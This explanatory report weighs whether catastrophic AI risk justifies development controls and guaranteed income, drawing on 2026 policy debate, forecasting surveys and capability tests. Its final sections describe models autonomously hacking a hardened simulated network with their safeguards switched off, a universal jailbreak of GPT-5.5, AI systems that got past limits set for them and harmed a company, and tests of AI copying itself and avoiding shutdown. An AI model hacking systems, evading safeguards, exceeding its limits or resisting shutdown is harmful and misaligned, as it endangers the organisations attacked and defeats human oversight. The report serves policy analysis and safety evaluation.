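# Whether catastrophic AI risk justifies strict development controls and guaranteed income

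## The measures proposed and the argument behind them

Development controls on artificial intelligence are legal limits on how companies train AI models, use them internally or release them. A guaranteed income is a government promise of regular cash payments that ensure a minimum income, for everyone or only for some people. Some AI developers, legislators and researchers want governments to adopt both. They expect AI to become far more capable within a few years and think it could then cause a catastrophe, put a large share of people out of work, or both. Critics say these measures are premature, unworkable or too costly.

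In the United States, the midterm elections of November 2026 moved this dispute into Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. President Donald Trump resists anything that could hinder the AI industry. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and Wiblin, a podcast host who favors a slowdown, doubts that strong AI rules could win that many yet. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) sees the threat of a veto as a chance to pass light-touch rules instead.

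The federal approach so far is largely voluntary. In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump that relies on internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes much stronger demands from early December. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency, and a group named Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all work on frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability at a given time.

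Guaranteed income gets less attention in Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers Senator Mark Warner's proposed National Workforce Transition Fund, which would pay for measures such as retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. The more prominent calls for regular cash payments come from outside Congress, including from the AI industry. Semafor lists Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the supporters.

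### The argument in five premises

No single advocate sets out the whole case in this form, but its parts fit together as follows:

1. AI may soon be far more capable than it is now.
2. AI that capable could cause a catastrophe.
3. It could also end the demand for much human work.
4. Waiting for proof of these harms may mean acting too late.
5. Governments should therefore act now.

The argument starts from a forecast of rapid progress. Many who hold it expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The forecast extends as far as superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has warned that self-improvement may be close, though some critics are unconvinced (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).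 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, find it plausible that progress to 2030 could slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Advocates usually warn that people could misuse AI, for example to make a biological weapon, or that AI could act against its makers' intentions. Wiblin thinks that unless companies slow down while their models are near the human level, they will more likely than not build superintelligent machines that have the wrong goals and can hide them.

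The job-loss premise depends on AI differing from earlier machines, which took over particular tasks and left people others to move to. If AI can substitute for human thinking in general, it may take over those other tasks as well. Ryan Bourne, an economic policy expert at Cato, rejects this in a statement to Semafor, citing comparative advantage. He argues that as machines do more of some tasks, people shift to the work where they are at the smallest disadvantage, and new industries appear.

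The case for development controls rests on the risk of catastrophe, while the case for guaranteed income rests on job loss. Guaranteed income would not stop an engineered pandemic, nor would testing models for dangerous biological knowledge help a laid-off bookkeeper. One can also accept one premise without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI is changing the labor market slowly, yet thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan dispute that the dangers justify such action in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, but they explain why the two views are compatible. Mass job loss can happen only after firms build products and reorganize their work, whereas an attacker with a capable model doesn't have to wait for either. Both cases depend on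 the forecast of rapid progress, so a plateau in AI capabilities would weaken both.

The premise about waiting also supports controls more strongly than income. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma": early action can lock in rules that do not work, and delay can leave society exposed. An October 2026 opinion essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that the problem is worse for catastrophes, because insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for an extinction. Money can at least partly repair the harm of unemployment, and governments can watch unemployment rise, so it is easier to hold income payments in reserve. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, responds in Semafor that a few companies may by then have captured the wealth that should fund the payments, and that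 clawing it back would be harder than claiming a share now.

### The range of measures

Proposals for governing AI development run from publishing documents to forbidding a whole class of systems. In rough order of strictness, they are:

- A transparency rule obliges companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, with no permission needed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposes one that would also protect employees who disclose problems, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.
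- Mandatory testing with a power to block release lets a company build a model but allows the government to keep it off the market if it fails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in June 2026.
- Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. The Common Dreams essay calls for a federal license, with independent evaluation before deployment and a power to halt training.
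- A waiting period bars a developer from using a new frontier model to improve its successors until a set time has passed. Amodei came to support this in November 2026 as a limit on recursive self-improvement.
- A pause stops frontier development for a time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants one as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.
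- A ban outlaws a kind of AI altogether. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot.

The order is only rough because much depends on the details. A short waiting period could burden a company less than a license that takes a year to get. What a ban covers depends on how it defines its target. The bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence defines it partly by particular abilities, such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. A system could in principle do all of that without surpassing people at most cognitive tasks.

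The income measures form a shorter range:

- Wage insurance pays workers who move to a lower-paid job the difference between the old wage and the new. Amodei supports it as a way to keep people moving into new careers.
- Expanded unemployment insurance gives more support to people who have lost their jobs. It is the priority in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary of policy proposals, for a world of roughly 10% unemployment.
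- Triggered payments start only when a measurable condition, fixed in advance, comes about. Bores wants to pay an "AI Dividend" on such triggers.
- Universal basic income (UBI) is a guaranteed income paid to everyone, without a means test or work requirement. Andrew Yang popularized it in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary.

Wage insurance and unemployment insurance are not strictly guaranteed incomes, because they replace lost earnings. They offer little to a graduate who never finds a first job, and even Bourne thinks AI is already harming entry-level hiring.

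Controls can also help protect incomes, since whatever slows AI tends to slow job loss, whereas income payments do not make AI safer. Lifland projects that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, with wide uncertainty.

### Amodei's case for both

The fullest attempt to join the two halves is Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei concedes that the critics were once right. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, Anthropic could already see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or misbehave in ways that threaten humanity, but it didn't know what form those risks would take or how to test for them. Laws written then could have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers.

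Amodei supports this with Anthropic's experience of its own voluntary safety rules. When a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, it is very likely that minor items will take up 95% of the compliance effort and that some of the largest risks will be missing from the list. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than a legislature can revise a law. Anthropic therefore backed transparency rules first, including laws in California and New York, so that the evidence they produced could inform stricter laws later.

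By June 2026 Amodei thought that time had come. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He now wanted regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. The rules would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation (a compute threshold). Qualified outsiders would test those models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favoritism.

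This evidence supports some parts of the proposal better than others. Amodei says the cyber risk has arrived, that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. By the standard Amodei applies to 2023 and 2024, the case for binding rules is strongest for cyber risk, one of the four areas. The proposal's design partly makes up for this, because a power to act on test results commits the government to less than a fixed list of safeguards does, and a wrong guess about the form of the danger would do less harm.

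The essay treats binding controls as due but basic income only as a contingency. Amodei would start with better measurement of job loss and with incentives to keep people employed, such as wage insurance. He would add long-term income support, possibly a UBI funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, only if job losses proved large and permanently lowered the demand for labor.

Amodei also runs a company that the rules would bind, which invites suspicion. The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026) raises the worry that AI leaders want a cosy cartel with captured regulators, meaning regulators whose rules are bent to serve the firms they regulate. The columnist finds the suspicion natural but still supports a slowdown, noting that governments regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear plants. Self-interest would not make the argument's premises false, but it is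 a good reason to care who writes the tests.

Amodei's view of which measures were premature changed quickly. The June essay warned against adopting measures stricter than testing before the evidence supported them. Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement of AI capabilities. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also called for legal speed limits, but still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

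### Four meanings of "premature"

Critics mean different things when they call these measures premature, so evidence that would satisfy one may not satisfy another.

Bourne argues that the harm is unproven. He grants that AI is displacing some tasks and reducing entry-level hiring in some industries, but he sees no rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations and calls a future of mass unemployment "conjecture". New data could confirm or refute this objection. Its weakness is that it assumes there will be time to respond once the data arrive, which the premise about waiting denies. That assumption is fairly safe for income support, but whether it holds for a catastrophe is the point in dispute.

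Narayanan and Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to guide policy. An insurer can price the risk of a car accident from a long record of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from an exact model of the deck. There is no such record or model for AI catastrophe, so the published numbers are personal judgments, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. The objection seems to apply even to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, because that record covers only short-range questions.

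Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out the danger. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. They accept transparency rules on that ground and reject licensing. The Irish Times columnist is similarly uncertain about the risks but reaches the opposite conclusion, that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain.

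A third objection is that, even if the danger is real, nobody yet knows how to write the rule. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica is not sure a ban would prohibit anything in particular without a definition that officials can enforce. Amodei held back in 2023 and 2024 for the same reason. The objection is stronger against permanent bans than against temporary measures, and it can even support a pause. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes that bill as too far-reaching but accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary until people have much better ideas about regulation.

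The remaining objection is that acting now has greater downsides than waiting. Kapoor and Narayanan make this objection to licensing in their later essay. They estimate that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Licensing leading companies would therefore gain only a few months' delay, and governments that wanted a longer one would have to restrict open models too, and then perhaps what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, by screening orders for synthetic biology or helping hospitals find their security flaws. They admit that American governments have been poor at this so far.

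In the pseudonymous forum essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues against a pause because heavy investment drives much of AI's present progress and a pause would probably scare investors away for a long time. The author also considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the harm from overregulation is minuscule compared with the harm from underregulation. Grace also expects that people would return to such a valuable technology after stopping, whereas wolajacy doubts that they could easily restart it.

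## Forecasts and surveys of catastrophe and job loss

The arguments for controls and for guaranteed income both start from predictions. Since 2022, researchers have collected such predictions from AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public. The answers differ enormously on catastrophe and somewhat less on jobs. On both topics, they depend a good deal on who answered and what exactly they had to predict.

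### The 2023 survey and the 2022 tournament

Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One version of their question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 1,321 researchers answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very large numbers, which pulled the mean well above the median. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

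The 5% is hard to use because this version of the question had no deadline and combined extinction with a loss of power that people might survive. Definitions affect the dates in the same survey even more. The researchers' median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that framing can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

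The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, used more precise questions. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks argued in teams and wrote out their reasons. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit that ran the tournament, report that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

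Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, compared with 24.6% for experts.

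Those misses are a reason to raise the superforecasters' risk estimates, but probably not all the way to the experts'. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who assumed that AI able to replace human labor would arrive by 2070 put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225%. Experts' estimates rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. Overall accuracy didn't favor either group's long-term estimates. The two groups scored about equally well over all 38 questions, and participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw.

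### Why argument barely narrowed the gap

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their views.

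Lack of effort doesn't explain this. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's case well. But a reader of the results noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population or well-being, and the skeptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, which matters for policy because a slow danger leaves time to respond.

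The disagreement reflected different starting points. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Eight weeks of debate was unlikely to settle which starting point fits AI better.

The participants also searched for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even learning the answer to that question would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Skeptics said that such demonstrations would move them more than theory did, so tests of real systems would persuade them more than further surveys.

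The project's design required participants who disagreed strongly. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the worried participants. The 20% figure is therefore not an estimate of what experts in general believe.

### The expert panel in 2026

The best current source is the panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They set it up to collect forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong, and they regularly survey more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, about 60 superforecasters, and 1,400 members of the public.

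Its wave on major risks ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The panel used the tournament's threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and forecast it under different assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at:

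| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. The panel's risk estimates are lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the tournament, but the panel draws on a broader group, so the difference doesn't show that worry has declined.

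The panel disagreed much less about smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, although superforecasters surveyed in 2022 had seen little risk of extinction. Panelists most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The case for measures against harms of this size, such as incident reporting and security testing, therefore doesn't depend on the dispute over extinction.

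The same panel also expects large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast was 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. Controls that delayed progress could also delay some of those gains, though many panelists thought poverty and weak health systems would limit the effect of new treatments.

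Events have already overtaken one of the panel's forecasts and nearly overtaken another:

- In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* records. The set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.
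- In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before that survey had even closed.

Something similar has happened with the forecast about regulation, at least in substance. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count toward the forecast because the models were already on the market.

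These misses make the panel's longer timelines doubtful too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. The definition is demanding, since one system has to outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Quick gains in programming don't guarantee that a system will meet this standard. Still, the panel's recent errors on AI capabilities have mostly been underestimates, so plans based on 2050 should allow for a much earlier date.

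### Forecasts of job loss

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of jobs. It uses forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, most of whom declined or never replied. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Adjusting for experience and region changed the main results little.

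Respondents considered three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. In the slow one AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave these average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Their median forecasts for the United States in 2050 were:

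| Measure | Recent level | Overall forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | about 4% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $91,864 | $100,000 |

An aging population accounts for much of the fall in the first row. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios, about 10 million jobs, to AI. That loss is serious but far from the end of work, and the economists expected the typical household to be richer in the rapid scenario. They were much less certain about the rapid scenario, however. Their combined forecasts gave a roughly one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050, which would mean that tens of millions of people had left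 the workforce.

The official unemployment rate hardly changes in these forecasts because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. A guaranteed income that started only when unemployment reached a set level could therefore miss most of the job loss that economists expect. A trigger based on labor force participation would catch more of it, but would have to account for the aging population.

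Company leaders have predicted far more job loss. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 5% overall and 6% under rapid progress. For workers aged 20 to 24, the group closest to Amodei's warning, they forecast 9.5% overall and 11% under rapid progress. The expert panel also predicted less disruption than Amodei. Its median expert thought that people with up to a year's experience would remain about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040, half their share in 2019.

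Amodei did not publish a model that others could use to check his prediction, but its deadline is short enough that data will show by 2030 whether it was right. The economists may have been too cautious, since they finished before most of 2026's advances in AI. Karger and colleagues found that the economists disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so better forecasts of AI progress alone would not settle the matter.

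The largest well-known figure comes from an October 2025 report by the Democratic staff of the Senate labor committee, who work under Sanders. It warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs, more than half the total, within ten years. The staff used ChatGPT to estimate from occupation descriptions how much of the work machines could technically take over, then added up the results. This method leaves out whether employers would find replacement worthwhile and what new work people might find, the questions on which economists disagree most. The figure is therefore weak evidence for how large any income program should be.

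The economists preferred targeted help, with 71.8% supporting retraining and 62.3% supporting expanded unemployment insurance. A UBI of $1,000 a month for every adult, funded by a 15% tax on goods and services, had 37.4% in favor and 38.2% against. The median economist expected it to lower labor force participation by two percentage points and leave economic growth unchanged.

These answers are limited evidence about guaranteed income in general, because the researchers asked about one design with one tax, and some economists objected mainly to the tax. The researchers also didn't specify a scenario when they asked whether respondents supported the policy. In written comments, some respondents thought rapid progress would make a UBI inevitable, and several economists doubted whether programs such as retraining could keep up. The study counts against a UBI now, but it doesn't rule out payments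 that begin if job losses become severe.

### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object that neither a record of similar events nor a reliable model supports estimates of catastrophe. This objection would matter less if some forecasters had proved their skill, but the two argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no track record could prove skill at forecasting rare events.

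A good record on elections or AI benchmarks is almost no evidence that a forecaster doesn't overstate the risk of extinction. Suppose one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event, while another knows it too but never reports less than 1%. The second will exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet their forecasts differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and even there their scores differ very little. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster was better under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

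They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to round up. Above all, they argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

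The tournament's later results support the point about track records, since accuracy did not predict views on risk. They count against another of the essay's claims, that forecasting specialists deserve more trust than AI experts if anyone does, because the specialists predicted AI progress less accurately. This does not show that either group underestimates the chance of extinction, but it weakens the suspicion that forecasters generally exaggerate what AI will do.

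Defenders of forecasting reply that governments cannot avoid making some estimate. A government that leaves AI unrestricted is in effect betting that the danger is small or that restrictions would not reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgment about probability. They favor policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and a reader of their essay asked why those policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. People who think it falls on whoever creates the danger will reject that answer, and forecasts cannot settle the disagreement.

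The objection does rule out some uses of these numbers. If a cost-benefit calculation recommends a ban at a risk of 1% but not at 0.01%, the surveys cannot settle whether to have one, because informed people give both estimates. That doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, as defense planners do with wars they consider unlikely. They also point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. A high estimate of danger is therefore not enough to justify licensing or a pause, because none of these surveys shows how much either would reduce the risk.

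Forecasts about jobs are more credible than forecasts of catastrophe because earlier technologies offer some comparison and the predictions for 2030 can soon be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of economic effects and AI milestones for similar reasons. Narayanan also co-wrote the paper that introduced the expert panel.

### Selection, interest and public opinion

Survey estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. They adapted the 2023 question, to which AI researchers had given a median answer of 5%, and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. People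 who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and the added assumption may have raised their answers further.

Reporting can also mislead. In the panel's first wave, experts predicted what percentage of panelists would later choose each scenario as the best match for 2030, but the original report presented those percentages as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) drew attention to the question's wording. A person can be almost certain that 30% of a panel will choose a scenario, but that is little evidence of how likely the scenario is. The institute corrected the report.

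Sponsors of these surveys and forecasts often have a stake in the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security professionals in its survey put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work. Company leaders have mixed motives, since warning that AI will replace office workers advertises their product but may also bring regulation.

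Polls of the general public are evidence of demand for government action and of which rules voters might accept, but not of how large the risk is. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This support does not seem to come from expecting more harm than experts do. In the panel's 2026 wave on risks, the public gave a 35% chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050, little more than half of the experts' figure.

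The pattern is similar for income. In the study by Karger and colleagues, 47.9% of the public supported the UBI, compared with 37.4% of economists, and 57.1% of the public supported a guaranteed job for any adult who wanted one, compared with 13.7% of economists. Yet the public expected labor force participation to fall less by 2050, to 60.0%, while economists expected it to fall to 58.3%.

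## Tests of AI systems and recorded incidents

The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory. Governments, companies and independent researchers have since tested many models. In July and September 2026, AI systems also got past limits OpenAI had set for them, and the first failure harmed another company.

### What a dangerous-capability test measures

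A dangerous-capability test measures how often an AI system succeeds at a task that could be used to do harm, such as breaking into a company's network, which is simulated for the test. For that ability to cause harm, someone must want to use the model that way, or the model must do it unprompted. The attack must also get around the model's safeguards and succeed against a target whose owners may notice and respond.

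A test can overstate the danger if its targets are easier than real ones, or understate it if the model could do better with more computation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. AISI found that the model's performance was still rising at that limit and expected it to rise further with more tokens.

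High benchmark scores don't guarantee good practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Predictions of job losses based on benchmark scores should allow for this.

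### Cyberattack

Results on hacking tests changed faster in 2026 than most people, including the testers, expected. AISI uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into on its own. In April, Mythos Preview solved a range named The Last Ones, which contained a weakness its designers had put there. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks it already had access to.

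AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with many of the protections a careful company would install and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models received one objective, control of the research part of the network, and no other guidance. AISI announced the results on December 1:

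| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models did original security research, testing hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

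The test conditions favored the attacker, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automatic software protected the machines, but no security team watched for intruders. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the most recent security updates. AISI had meant the models to break through an outer layer first, but a setup error let them reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials.

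These limitations make the test a poor guide to how the models would fare against a well-run company, but they don't explain why the two newer models succeeded every time while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The test is therefore stronger evidence of a jump in ability between model generations than of the absolute level of danger.

The lack of human defenders is probably the largest gap in these tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from Sol's 85%, but 52% in evading detection, up from 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. A model that breaks in easily but is often detected is less dangerous to organizations that monitor their systems for intrusions, though many organizations don't do this.

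Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he called it a significant step up, and the centre advised organizations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

Safeguards on the public versions offer some protection, though it is hard to say how much. When AISI tested OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around the model's safeguards generally. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Safeguards offer even less protection on open-weight models, because users can remove them.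 AISI thinks such models may have comparable hacking abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

### Biological weapons

The best experiment in biology is more reassuring, but it is already dated. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

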